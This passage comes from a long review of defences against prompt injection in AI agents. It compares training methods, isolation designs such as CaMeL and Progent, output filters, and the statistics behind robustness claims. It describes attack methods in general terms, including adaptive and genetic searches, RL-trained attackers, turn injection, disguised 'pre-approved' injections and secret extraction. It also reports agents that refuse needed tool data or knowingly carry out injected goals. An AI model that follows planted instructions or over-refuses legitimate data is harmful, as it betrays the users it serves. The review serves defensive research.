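Supervised fine-tuning gave a lower worst-case ASR than reinforcement learning with every collection of attacks, but it also reduced utility more. Llama lost the most utility when trained on RL-Hammer's attacks, dropping from 39 completed ordinary tasks to 15. Its worst-case ASR of 15.0% may be due as much to that loss of ability as to resistance. This problem was smaller with PIPETTE's attacks, which produced both the lowest ASR and the highest utility in three of the four settings.

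He and colleagues suggest why each method loses utility. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a correct sequence of actions but gives it no feedback when it does something else. Reinforcement learning does give feedback, but only one number for the whole run. An agent that ignores the injection and then stops too early gets 0, the same as an agent that pays the attacker, so the number doesn't identify which action was wrong.

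PIPETTE's own training method therefore adds a reward for each token that the agent writes. During training, the developer knows exactly which text is the injection. The training program can therefore calculate how likely the model would have been to write the token y under two different instructions:

r(y) = log [ π(y | context, ignore the injection) / π(y | context, obey the injection) ]

Here π is the model's probability for the token. If the token would have a probability of 0.6 if the model were told to ignore the injection and 0.1 if it were told to obey it, r is log 6, or about 1.8. If the probabilities are swapped, r is about −1.8. When an agent pays a bill, the right account number should therefore get a positive reward and the attacker's account number a negative one.

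The program subtracts the batch average from r, limits the result to between −2 and 2, multiplies it by 0.1 and adds it to the advantage for the whole run. It compares two similar instructions because adding any text to the prompt can change how the model writes. With only the instruction to ignore the injection, the agent might earn a reward for an irrelevant change, such as ending its reasoning early. The comparison should cancel much of that effect.

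PIPETTE also trains the agent to check in writing whether each action serves the user's task. The table shows how each addition affected Qwen3-4B. Every trained version used the same collection of attacks.

| Training | ChatInject ASR | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Reward for the whole run | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| Adding the written check | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
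| Adding the reward for each token | 1.4% | 58.1% | 64.9% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks accounts for nearly all of the fall in ASR. The additions mainly help the agent finish its tasks. The final gain in benign utility over the undefended model is three tasks out of 97, so it is safer to conclude that training didn't reduce utility than that training raised it.

The first trained version in this table had a worst-case ASR of 20.0% in the earlier comparison. ChatInject alone hijacked it in only 3.6% of 420 cases. The automated searches probably account for most of the difference, though the earlier test also used tasks that were easier to attack.

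### The full system under repeated attack

He and colleagues tested the finished version of PIPETTE on three models, using TAP and the genetic search on the same 40 tasks. For Llama and Qwen3.6-27B, they compared it with other defences that change the model's weights. SecOPD trains a model given data containing an injection to imitate a model given the same data without the injection.

| Model | Defence | TAP | Genetic search | Benign utility |
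|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MetaSecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI's own training only | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.5% |

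PIPETTE's most impressive results are on the two larger models. On GPT-OSS-20B, the genetic search hijacked 37 of the 40 tasks before PIPETTE's training and 4 afterwards, while benign utility hardly changed. However, resisting the attack did reduce Qwen3.6-27B's utility under attack, from 97.5% to between 87.5% and 90.0%.

Most of PIPETTE's advantage over the other trained defences does not show up in static tests. On AgentDojo's static attacks, the average attack success rate on Llama was 0.8% for MetaSecAlign and 0.4% for PIPETTE. On Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD and PIPETTE were both at about 0.5%, but the genetic search succeeded six times as often against SecOPD as against PIPETTE.

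However, with only 40 tasks, each hijacked task changes these rates by 2.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 24% for 4 successful attacks in 40, and 0% to about 9% for none. Even those ranges apply only to tasks like these 40, which He and colleagues chose because static attacks had already succeeded on them against undefended Qwen3-4B. They describe the results as a stress test rather than an estimate for all of AgentDojo.

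The attackers were also weak by current standards. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote the injections, and another model of that size judged how close each attempt had come. TAP succeeded on only 3 of the 40 tasks against undefended Llama, which left little room to measure how much a defence helped there. A stronger attacking model can find failures that weaker ones miss, as Kurakin and colleagues saw with Gemini 4 Argon.

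PIPETTE's stated threat model includes an attacker who knows how the defence works, but He and colleagues ran both searches with the public prompts and added no instructions about PIPETTE. An informed attacker might, for example, try to write injections that pass the agent's written check. Leaving out this information could matter, because Nasr and colleagues' attack on MELON was more successful when the attacker knew the design.

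There are no results for Qwen3-4B in this final test, although the choice of training attacks seemed to matter most for that model. PIPETTE also goes through the cycle only once, attacking the undefended model and then training it. He and colleagues acknowledge that a single round can't find weaknesses that the training itself introduces. They leave further rounds for later work, and note that an attacker trained in the same way might succeed too rarely against the hardened model to learn.

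The training and test tasks are also somewhat related. The training tasks come from AgentDyn, a benchmark that extends AgentDojo. The two share tools for email, calendars, banking and files, and some of the attackers' goals are similar, though no task appears in both. A company's own software could differ from the training environment much more than AgentDojo does.

On the same 97 ordinary tasks, the RETA paper reports a benign utility of 48.5% for undefended Llama and 46.4% for MetaSecAlign, while the PIPETTE paper reports 40.2% and 29.9%. In the PIPETTE tests, MetaSecAlign received tool outputs in a special input role, which might explain part of the gap for MetaSecAlign but not the gap for undefended Llama. Small differences in utility on Llama are therefore hard to interpret, and MetaSecAlign may be a stronger competitor than PIPETTE's comparison suggests.

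### Changing the training instead of the attacks

Shah and colleagues, who work independently of the PIPETTE team, kept the training attacks fixed and varied what the model learned from them. They used 500 injections built from SecAlign's two crude templates and added 500 ordinary instructions to protect the model's usefulness.

They trained five reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, in two ways. Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT) teaches a model to reproduce the reasoning and answer that it gave before anyone added the injection. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) works on the model's activations, the numbers that it computes internally as it reads a text. It minimises

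Σ over layers ℓ and positions t of ‖ h(attacked prompt)[ℓ, t] − h₀(clean prompt)[ℓ, t] ‖²

Here h denotes the activations of the model being trained and h₀ those of the original model. The sum covers only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, typically about six tokens of chat formatting that mark where the user's message stops and the reply begins. If the model's internal state at that point is the same as it would have been without the injection, the model should write the same answer.

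Shah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. The table compares these attackers with static attacks on the same benchmark, AlpacaFarm, where an attack succeeds if the reply starts with a specified word.

| Model | Static, ACT | Static, BCT | Adaptive, no defence | Adaptive, ACT | Adaptive, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2% | 1.0% | 100% | 63.0% | 80.6% |
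| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 2.5% | 96.3% | 59.3% | 94.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.0% | 3.1% | 100% | 96.3% | 98.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3% | 27.6% | 100% | 37.0% | 57.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 34.2% | 17.8% | 90.9% | 49.5% | 42.6% |

On the first three models, training on two crude templates almost eliminated successful static attacks but left most cases open to an adaptive attacker. Some of the rise in attack success comes from how Shah and colleagues counted. They averaged the static figures over single attempts, but counted a case as broken by the adaptive attacker if any of eight attempts succeeded. On Gemma, a more detailed table in the same paper gives a 100% attack success rate against both defences, so neither offered any real protection.

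The comparison between ACT and BCT is more informative, since both used the same attacks. On Qwen3-8B, the two were within two points in the static test, but the adaptive attacker broke 59.3% of cases with ACT and 94.4% with BCT. So what the model learns from each attack can matter a lot, even when the set of attacks is just as narrow. Phi-4-reasoning is the only model where BCT resisted the adaptive attacker better than ACT, but its accuracy on one set of ordinary tasks also fell from 69.6% to 6.7%.

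ACT also reduced accuracy on the same ordinary tasks, from 88.8% to 72.1% on GPT-OSS-20B and from 80.0% to 68.3% on Qwen3-1.7B, but by only about one point each on Qwen3-8B and Gemma. The adaptive attacker seems to have been rather weak on GPT-OSS-20B. With eight attempts it broke 37.0% of the cases defended by ACT, while the static templates succeeded 39.3% of the time with one attempt each. An attacker who tried all the static templates would probably have done better than the adaptive one.

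Against jailbreaks, narrow training worked much better. Shah and colleagues trained each model on about 100 harmful requests, each paired with a rewritten version that got the undefended model to comply. A new adaptive attacker then had 40 attempts at each test request. Without a defence, the attacker succeeded on 88% to 100% of requests. With ACT, it succeeded on at most 1% for three of the models, 14% for Qwen3-1.7B and 33% for Gemma. With BCT, it succeeded on 1% to 57%.

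This is a counterexample to the idea that a defence trained on a small, fixed set of attacks must fail against adaptive ones, but the distribution shift may have been small. The training attacks came from PAIR, a method in which one language model rewrites jailbreaks aimed at another, and the adaptive attacker also started from examples of PAIR's jailbreaks. A jailbreak defence also has the easier job, since it only has to refuse. Shah and colleagues checked usefulness by measuring accuracy on a general knowledge test, which wouldn't reveal whether the models had started to refuse harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

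Another method that starts from templates has the model learn from its own mistakes. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, invent 38 attack goals. They put these goals into a ready-made template and inserted the results at random places in the records of 402 user tasks. At each step, they sampled three possible actions from the agent, some of them unsafe. Claude then explained why the right action was better than the sampled ones, and they trained the agent on both the explanation and the right action.

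RL-Hammer's final ASR on InjecAgent was below 20% against the resulting agent, compared with over 60% against MetaSecAlign. Wang and colleagues had not trained the agent on any of RL-Hammer's attacks, so this is further evidence that a defence can improve without a more varied collection of attacks. However, the explanations came from Claude, a much more capable model, so the agent may have learned as much from Claude's judgement as from its own failures.

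### What jailbreak studies and the laboratories report

The best test of variety would keep the training set the same size, so that the effect of variety isn't confused with that of quantity. Dabas and colleagues, whose dictionary method PIPETTE adapts, did this for jailbreaks by varying how many attack skills a training set of fixed size covered. According to Damianakis and Psounis, robustness to unseen jailbreaks improved as coverage increased. This result from another team supports PIPETTE's explanation, but it isn't direct evidence about prompt injection.

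Damianakis and Psounis also cite HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, for the finding that adversarial training protects least against attacks unlike those used in training. They have not yet trained a defence on AutoPI's attacks. It is therefore unknown whether training on AutoPI's wider range of techniques would make an agent more robust than training on, say, the attacks from Climbing the Hill, which succeed more often but use fewer techniques.

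According to Damianakis and Psounis, the companies that train the largest models have reached similar conclusions in practice. Google DeepMind trains Gemini on a broad variety of attacks because a model trained on hand-written ones may not generalise to others. For Gemini 4, it rewards its automated attacker for finding fundamentally different ways to manipulate the model, rather than for new wordings.

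Google also has evidence that a general search for attacks can miss a weakness that a narrower one finds. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 60% of scenarios when the attacker could use any technique, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use turn injection, which fakes a new turn in the conversation. The unrestricted attacker could also have used turn injection, but evidently didn't use it enough. A training set built from the general search could therefore contain too few examples of the technique that works best.

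*GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trains by self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another. Damianakis and Psounis report that the attacker also collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender, and that OpenAI now requires it not to settle on one style. If using a single defender is part of the problem, training against several different ones might help, since one trick is less likely to beat them all.

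Anthropic found a different kind of gap when training Claude Opus 5.5, according to Damianakis and Psounis's account of the system card. It trained the model to recognise injections in tool results, but early versions then became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted into the conversation. The model may have learned to reject instructions in tool results rather than planted instructions in general, and so treated everything in the user's message as the user's own words. Training on more strategies, even all 34 techniques in PIAtlas, wouldn't necessarily have prevented this if every attack had still arrived through a tool.

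## Do defences that do not depend on recognising attacks avoid the problem?

Some defences check whether the agent's next action serves the user's task, keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions, or search the output for information that must never leave the system. Because these defences do not depend on whether a text looks like an attack, unfamiliar wording helps an attacker less, but the attacker may still find something else to exploit.

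### Checking actions against the user's task

RETA relies on the fact that an attacker can reword an injection but can't change what the user asked for. Before each set of tool calls, the agent writes out two checks. It first identifies anything in the latest tool output meant to divert it from the user's task, then verifies that its planned calls follow from that task alone. During training, a larger model, Qwen3-14B, reads this reasoning and gives each step half a point for each check it passes. The agent also earns separate, more heavily weighted rewards for rejecting the attacker's task and completing the user's.

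He and colleagues measured what the written check adds to supervised fine-tuning on attacks, using Qwen3-4B.

| Training | ASR, unseen static attacks | ASR, genetic search | Utility under static attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 57.5% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 19.6% | 40.0% | 40.8% | 49.5% |
| Fine-tuning with the check | 4.19% | 27.5% | 51.2% | 54.6% |

The check improved all four results, though the two static figures are uncertain because the paper may have a copying error. The genetic search figures don't have this problem, but they show an improvement of only five tasks out of 40. In PIPETTE, where the model had already trained on varied attacks, the check mainly raised utility under attack and had little effect on ChatInject's success rate. The check may therefore reduce attack success most when the rest of the training is weak.

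The finished version of RETA combines the check with reinforcement learning on varied attacks. Six adaptive attacks succeeded against it 2.9% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for MetaSecAlign on the same model. But the agent completed only 55.8% of its users' tasks during those attacks, the lowest figure among the nine systems tested, including the undefended one. On Llama-3.1-8B it completed the most tasks, but attacks succeeded only slightly less often against it than against MetaSecAlign (3.8% compared with 5.0%).

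The user's task is fixed, but the model still has to learn how to check actions against it. The model also reads the attacker's text while deciding whether an action follows from the task, so an attacker can argue that it does, perhaps by describing a payment as a step the request requires. He et al. acknowledge that the agent learns this check from the attacks sampled in training, which is why RETA also needs varied attacks.

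When they inspected failures, they found a second weakness. In some runs, the agent wrote that the injected goal was untrusted but then carried it out. The reward does not test whether an action agrees with the reasoning before it. In other runs, the agent refused to use any data from a tool, even when the user's task required it. PIPETTE's wording of the second check addresses this by stating that tool outputs may supply data for the user's goal but cannot authorise a new goal.

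As in their PIPETTE tests, He and colleagues ran the genetic search without any information about the check, so an attacker who knows about it might do better. The check also takes time. On Qwen3-4B, RETA took 2.1 to 2.7 times as long per task as the undefended agent, although He and colleagues reduced the extra time to 0.6 seconds or less in PIPETTE.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

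Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent's work between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a planner model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A second model reads untrusted documents and extracts specific information, but has no access to tools. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

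Suppose a user asks CaMeL to pay a bill. The planner might write a program that opens the bill, gets the amount and account number from the second model, and sends the payment. If the bill contains an instruction to email the user's files to a stranger, the program won't do so, however the instruction is worded, because it has no step that sends email.

The attacker can still get the second model to return the wrong account number. CaMeL therefore labels each value with where it came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the labels and allows or denies the call. For example, a policy could block payments to any account number that came from a document until the user approves.

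*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that without these policies, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded against CaMeL running on MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, every attack failed, but utility collapsed. Two further injections got past the planner itself when the policies were off. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the planner, without having read the file, wrote a loop that carried out whatever instructions the file contained.

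According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), isolation guarantees the sequence of actions only if the model that reads untrusted text controls no part of that sequence. Some ordinary requests, such as "do whatever this email asks", don't meet this condition because the planner can't set the steps in advance. Asking the user to approve each step restores some control, but users may tire of approving and an attacker can try to mislead them.

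He and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo for the PIPETTE paper. On Qwen3-4B, five static attacks succeeded 1.71% of the time on average with CaMeL and 33.3% without a defence. The rates for individual attacks ranged only from 0.95% to 2.86%, whereas PromptGuard's ranged from 0% to 31%. A narrow range is expected if CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on how an attack looks. With CaMeL, utility under attack fell from 44.48% to 37.05%, and benign utility from 61.9% to 57.7%. He and colleagues ran no adaptive attacks against CaMeL.

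A success rate slightly above zero doesn't necessarily mean the isolation failed. Two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, and *The LLMbda Calculus* explains both. In one, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's checker counted the quotation as a successful attack. In the other, the user told the agent to make a payment according to a document. CaMeL's threat model excludes that case because the user handed the decision to the document.

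CaMeL also assumes that the request its planner reads is trustworthy. A user who pastes in text from an attacker breaks this assumption, and another agent can also break it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an email agent whose planner reads an injected instruction directly, which lets the attacker change the agent's actions and extract private data.

### An adaptive test of Progent

Isolation has had far less adaptive testing than filters have. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) criticise researchers for validating CaMeL, Progent and similar systems on static benchmarks, the method that had made earlier prompt defences look strong. The paper notes that Progent's developers had tried adaptive attacks, so its abstract overstates the problem in saying that every such system has had only static validation.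 The team works for LaunchSafe, which builds agent security tools on the same general design.

Progent checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what arguments, without needing a separate planner. *Progent* (2025) reports that this reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 41.2% to 2.2%. Ordinary code enforces the rules, but a language model can write them for each task and loosen them after reading tool outputs, so an attacker could try to manipulate that model into allowing harmful calls.

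Narisetty and colleagues wrote an injection that presented the harmful action as a routine, pre-approved step, hoping the model would add it to the rules. They used Qwen2.5-7B both as the agent and to write the rules, and ran the experiment three times on eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Environment | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
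|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one overall. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the disguise made the injection less persuasive to the agent, but they didn't test this by running the same attack on the undefended agent. They also used a single template and didn't revise it in response to failures, so the attack was adaptive only in that they designed it around Progent. The result is encouraging, but Progent has not yet been tested against the kind of search that broke the filters.

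In this test, Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL had a smaller effect in its original evaluation. The agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL, compared with 84% without it, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that CaMeL can leak private information indirectly, for instance through an error that an attacker triggers on purpose.

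### Separation inside the model

A developer can also mark which text is untrusted and train the model to use the marks. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, do this by adjusting attention heads, the components that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. For each head, training learns gates that scale its attention to trusted and untrusted tokens:

new weight ∝ old weight × σ(g)

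Here g is the learned value for that head and that kind of token, and σ maps it to a number between 0 and 1. Training can make a head that helps the model follow instructions ignore untrusted text, while other heads still attend to it.

Shilov and colleagues reuse MetaSecAlign's recipe, so their training attacks are just as narrow. But a gate depends only on where a token came from, so it can't learn to recognise particular attack phrases. On GPT-OSS-20B, the best RL-Hammer attacker succeeded 97% of the time without a defence, 85% with the MetaSecAlign recipe and 10% with the gates.

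Some of this difference may be due to the attack used. RL-Hammer succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts against the gated model, so it had few successes to learn from. An attack with access to the model's weights reached a 50% success rate against the gated model, though it needed about three times as much computation as it did against the other two versions. The gates made attacks harder, but they don't guarantee, as CaMeL does, that untrusted text can't add an action to the plan.

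### Checking outputs in ordinary code

The simplest of these defences checks the model's output and ignores the attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, such as an access token, into a model's instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The attacker is the user, so this is closer to a jailbreak than to an injection planted in a document. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing.

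The attacker sent ten prompts per round, rewrote the most successful ones and tried new strategies. A reply scored 0.3 for each secret it contained and less for the bot's name or a long phrase from its instructions. Deep and colleagues counted a defence as broken once a reply scored 0.9, the score for all three secrets.

| Defence | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| Input filter (fixed patterns and a language model) | 39 |
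| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Priority levels for instructions | 247 |
| Rules repeated at the start and end | 277 |
| Output filter | Not broken in 500 |

Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke when used alone. But when all the defences except the output filter were combined, no reply in 5,000 attacks scored above 0.10, which is too low for even one secret to have appeared in its original form.

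The output filter blocked any reply that contained text from the instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000, so the total may cover only one of the two configurations that included the filter.)

This perfect result is less informative than it looks, because the scoring program, like the filter, searched for exact text. The filter therefore blocked nearly everything that the program could count as a leak. If the model had spelled out a secret letter by letter or encoded it, both could have missed it. The attack was adaptive, but it used these scores to choose which prompts to improve, so nothing steered it towards encoded leaks, the filter's most obvious weakness. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching misses encoded and paraphrased secrets. They suggest adding a language model to detect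 them, but the defence would then depend again on which disguises that model can recognise.

Guarding known secrets is still much easier than judging actions. The developer knows the three strings in advance and can search every reply for them. A long random token is unlikely to occur by chance, so the search should raise few false alarms. The correct decision also depends only on the reply, since no user should ever receive the token. By contrast, whether a payment is right depends on what the user asked for and where the account number came from, and nobody can list all the harmful payments in advance.

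A developer can often avoid the problem by keeping secrets out of the prompt, as Deep and colleagues recommend. A separate program can hold a secret, such as a token, and use it when the model requests an operation. The model then has no secret to reveal, although an attacker might still get it to request the wrong operation.

### Where the dependence goes

RETA reduces its dependence on the training attacks but doesn't remove it, because the agent learns how to apply the check from those attacks. CaMeL needs no attack examples. Its security depends instead on a trustworthy request, a plan that doesn't hand control to a document, and policies that cover the dangerous cases. An exact output filter also needs no attack examples, but it protects only the strings on its list, in the forms it searches for.

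People who write rules can also prepare only for attacks they know about. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared four sets of rules for an agent's tool calls on 33 attack variants that would cause harm if nothing stopped them.

| Rules | Variants allowed |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 27 of 33 |
| Simple checks on arguments | 18 of 33 |
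| Stricter checks on arguments | 6 of 33 |
| Permissions limited to the user's task | 1 of 33 |

In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a single fixed attack succeeded about 15% of the time against both simple and stricter argument checks. An attacker who could make 25 attempts and vary details such as recipients and file paths succeeded 84.6% of the time against the simple checks and 30.8% against the stricter ones. The rules and the search for variants were real code, but the researchers assumed how often the model would obey an injection. The result shows that a static test can miss a badly written rule, but not how often this happens in practice.

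In another test of the task-limited permissions, using two real models and static attacks, the smaller model attempted the attacker's action in 64% of cases and the larger in 84%, but the rules let the attack through in only 1.3% and 7.7%. The agent could therefore stay fairly safe even when the injection had misled its model.

In the simulation, the attacks that got past these permissions used actions the agent was allowed to take. An agent with permission to write a report could put a false statement in it, and one with permission to send an email could include a link to a fraudulent website. Stricter checks on recipients or file paths wouldn't stop either attack, because the harm is in the content. To block them, the developer would again need a way to judge text an attacker has influenced.

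## What does a robustness test entitle a developer to claim?

When Nasr and colleagues put PIGuard in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro, it stopped all of AgentDojo's standard static attacks, but an adaptive search got past it in 71% of cases. The first result lets a developer claim that PIGuard stops one well-known attack, which is much weaker than the claim that it stops prompt injection. The table gives the strongest claim that a good result on each kind of test supports.

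| Test | Strongest claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of one pool of texts | The filter separates attacks from harmless texts in this pool | Texts from any other source |
| New data source | The filter also works on this source, at a threshold fixed beforehand | Other sources, and attackers who try to evade the filter |
| Static attacks from families left out of training | The defence resists these unfamiliar attacks as written | Revised versions of the same attacks |
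| Adaptive attack with a stated budget | This attacker, with this knowledge and this many attempts, succeeded at this rate | Stronger attackers, larger budgets and strategies that the search neglected |
| Adaptive attack spread over strategies | The same, for each strategy on a published list | Combinations of strategies, and strategies that aren't on the list |
| Guarantee by design | Untrusted text can't cause certain actions if the stated assumptions hold | Whether the assumptions hold, and what harm the permitted actions can do |

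A developer whose defence passes a test lower in the table still needs the earlier ones. A filter could resist an adaptive attacker on emails and still flag half of a law firm's documents, which only a test on legal text would reveal. Fomin therefore treats adaptive attacks and tests on new data sources as complementary checks before deployment.

Results on new sources are also more informative when reported separately for each source. Across all of Fomin's data, the random split overstated performance by an average of 8.4 points, but that average included several sources of harmless text on which the classifier did almost perfectly in both tests. On five datasets that mix attacks with harmless text, the overstatement was 12.5 points.

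Damianakis and Psounis give a good example of how to word a static result. They took injections that had worked on an undefended Qwen3.6-35B and replayed them unchanged against three system-level defences, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE. On 351 scenarios, 7.7% of the injections worked again with Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE. Damianakis and Psounis call these rates a lower bound on what their attacker could achieve, because it had not adapted to the defences. They also report that the defences cut benign utility by 18 to 32 points.

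When a defence such as CaMeL offers a guarantee by design, a developer should check the assumptions behind that guarantee, for example whether the planner ever reads untrusted text and whether a policy covers every dangerous tool. Rewording injections can't show whether CaMeL works, because its protection doesn't depend on their wording. If the assumptions hold, the developer can claim that an email can't add a tool call to the agent's plan. Calling the agent "immune to prompt injection" would still be too strong, because the email could supply false data for a call already in the plan.

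### What an omitted class of attack does to the result

Damianakis and Psounis use a short inequality to explain why a test should cover many kinds of attack. Let R_c(f) be the share of scenarios in which a target f withstands a best-effort attacker who may use only attacks of class c. If C is the set of all classes and a test covers only some of them, S, then

min over c in S of R_c(f) ≥ min over c in C of R_c(f)

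C contains every class in S, so its lowest value can't be higher than the lowest value in S. Leaving out a class can therefore make the defence look stronger, but never weaker. Suppose a model withstands role-play in 90% of scenarios, claims of authority in 75% and faked tool outputs in 40%. A developer who tests only role-play and claims of authority will report a lowest value of 75%, when the true figure is 40%.

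Leaving an attack class out of a test cannot raise the attack success rate (ASR) of the worst class, meaning the one that succeeds most often. It can raise the average ASR and make the defence look worse if the omitted class never works. An attacker who may use every class can succeed more often than the worst class's ASR suggests, because different classes may break different scenarios.

According to Damianakis and Psounis, the usual agent benchmarks contain only two to four of the six classes in their taxonomy. A developer can't easily guess which classes are safe to leave out. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) compared open commands to override the user's request with injections disguised as ordinary material from fields such as finance and law. The disguised injections worked better on Haiku and Llama, but on Gemini they succeeded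 21.1% of the time and the open commands 38.9%. A developer who had tested only Haiku and Llama might have left out the more effective attack on Gemini.

Damianakis and Psounis illustrate the inequality with Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose resistance fell from 60% of scenarios to 36% when the attacker had to use turn injection. They take both figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

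But the unrestricted attacker could use turn injection too, so the example shows that the search was incomplete, not that the test left out a class of attacks. A developer who wants to claim that a defence resists a class of attacks therefore needs an attacker who spends a serious budget on that class, not just one who is allowed to use it.

### What a small number of trials can rule out

Even a well-chosen set of attacks leaves statistical uncertainty. If the true ASR is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

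p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

| Successes | Trials | 95% upper bound on ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 39% |
| 0 | 13 | 21% |
| 0 | 40 | 7% |
| 0 | 100 | 3% |
| 0 | 300 | 1% |

To claim an attack success rate (ASR) below 1% with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 300 independent trials with no successful attacks. If none of 40 trials succeeds, the upper bound on the ASR is 7%. Some calculators give 9% because they use a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% above its upper end instead of 5%.

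*BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening genetic designs produced by AI agents, understates the uncertainty in one of its results. In one test, a reassuring claim about defensive research changed none of Llama-4-Maverick's verdicts on six hazardous cases. The paper gives a bootstrapped 95% interval of 0% to 0%. Bootstrapping resamples the observed results, and the attack failed in all six cases, so every new sample also gives 0% and the interval has no width. The exact upper bound is 39%. For DeepSeek-v4-flash, which gave no readable verdicts, the paper correctly reports "not measured" instead of 0%.

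A small test can still be useful if the developer describes it properly. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) planted fixed instructions in the logs that language models read when they sort security alerts. One model read planted text in 13 cases and another in 7, and neither dismissed an alert because of it. When the planted text filled every field the attacker could write to, the first model dismissed one alert. The paper concludes that such instructions rarely work and calls them "a weak test".

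The formula also assumes that trials are independent, which benchmark scenarios often aren't. AgentDojo makes its 949 scenarios by pairing 97 user tasks with various attack goals, so each user task appears about ten times. If some tasks are easy to hijack whatever the goal, the results for those tasks rise and fall together. Statisticians adjust for this with

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

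where m is the number of scenarios per user task and ρ is the correlation between their results. With an assumed correlation of 0.2, the 949 scenarios give about as much information as 344 independent ones. The upper bound after no successes would then be 0.9% instead of 0.3%. A test with no successes can't show what ρ is, so the developer has to take it from an undefended model or make a cautious assumption.

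Testing each strategy separately also requires more trials. Running 40 for each of PIAtlas's 34 techniques would take 1,360. If no attack succeeded, the 95% upper bound on any one technique's success rate would be 7%. For all 34 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each would have to rise to about 15%.

None of these bounds covers attacks that the tester didn't sample. Kurakin and colleagues tested three Gemini Flash models as attackers against Gemini 4 Argon, and none succeeded in 100 scenarios, which would give an upper bound of 3% on their success rate. (Another table in the paper puts the target's resistance to one of them at 99.1%.) With the same number of queries, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13% of scenarios when it was used to attack itself. The 3% bound would have been correct for the Flash attackers, but it couldn't be used to predict how often a better attacker would succeed.

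Small counts can also make attacks look better than they are. According to the abstract of Damianakis and Psounis's AutoPI paper, the system's attack success rate against Claude Haiku 5.5 was 20% to 50% higher than its rivals'. These figures come from 6 broken scenarios compared with 5 in a set of 97, and 6 compared with 4 in a set of 57. The 95% interval for 6 out of 97 is about 2% to 13%, so these results can't show which attacker is better.

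### When the attack fails

An attack may fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak. The optimiser may be poorly suited to the problem, the budget may be too small, or the attacker may get too few rewards to learn from. RL-Hammer, for example, learned almost nothing from training against a well-defended model until Wen and colleagues added an easier target.

One model's robustness results can vary widely with the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues tested Gemini 3.8 Flash against different attackers on the same 100 scenarios, with the same limit of 150 queries. The model withstood attacks in 91% of scenarios when the attacker was another copy of Gemini 3.8 Flash with no stored strategies. This fell to 61% when that attacker could save strategies that worked, and to 5% when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon, which could also save its strategies.

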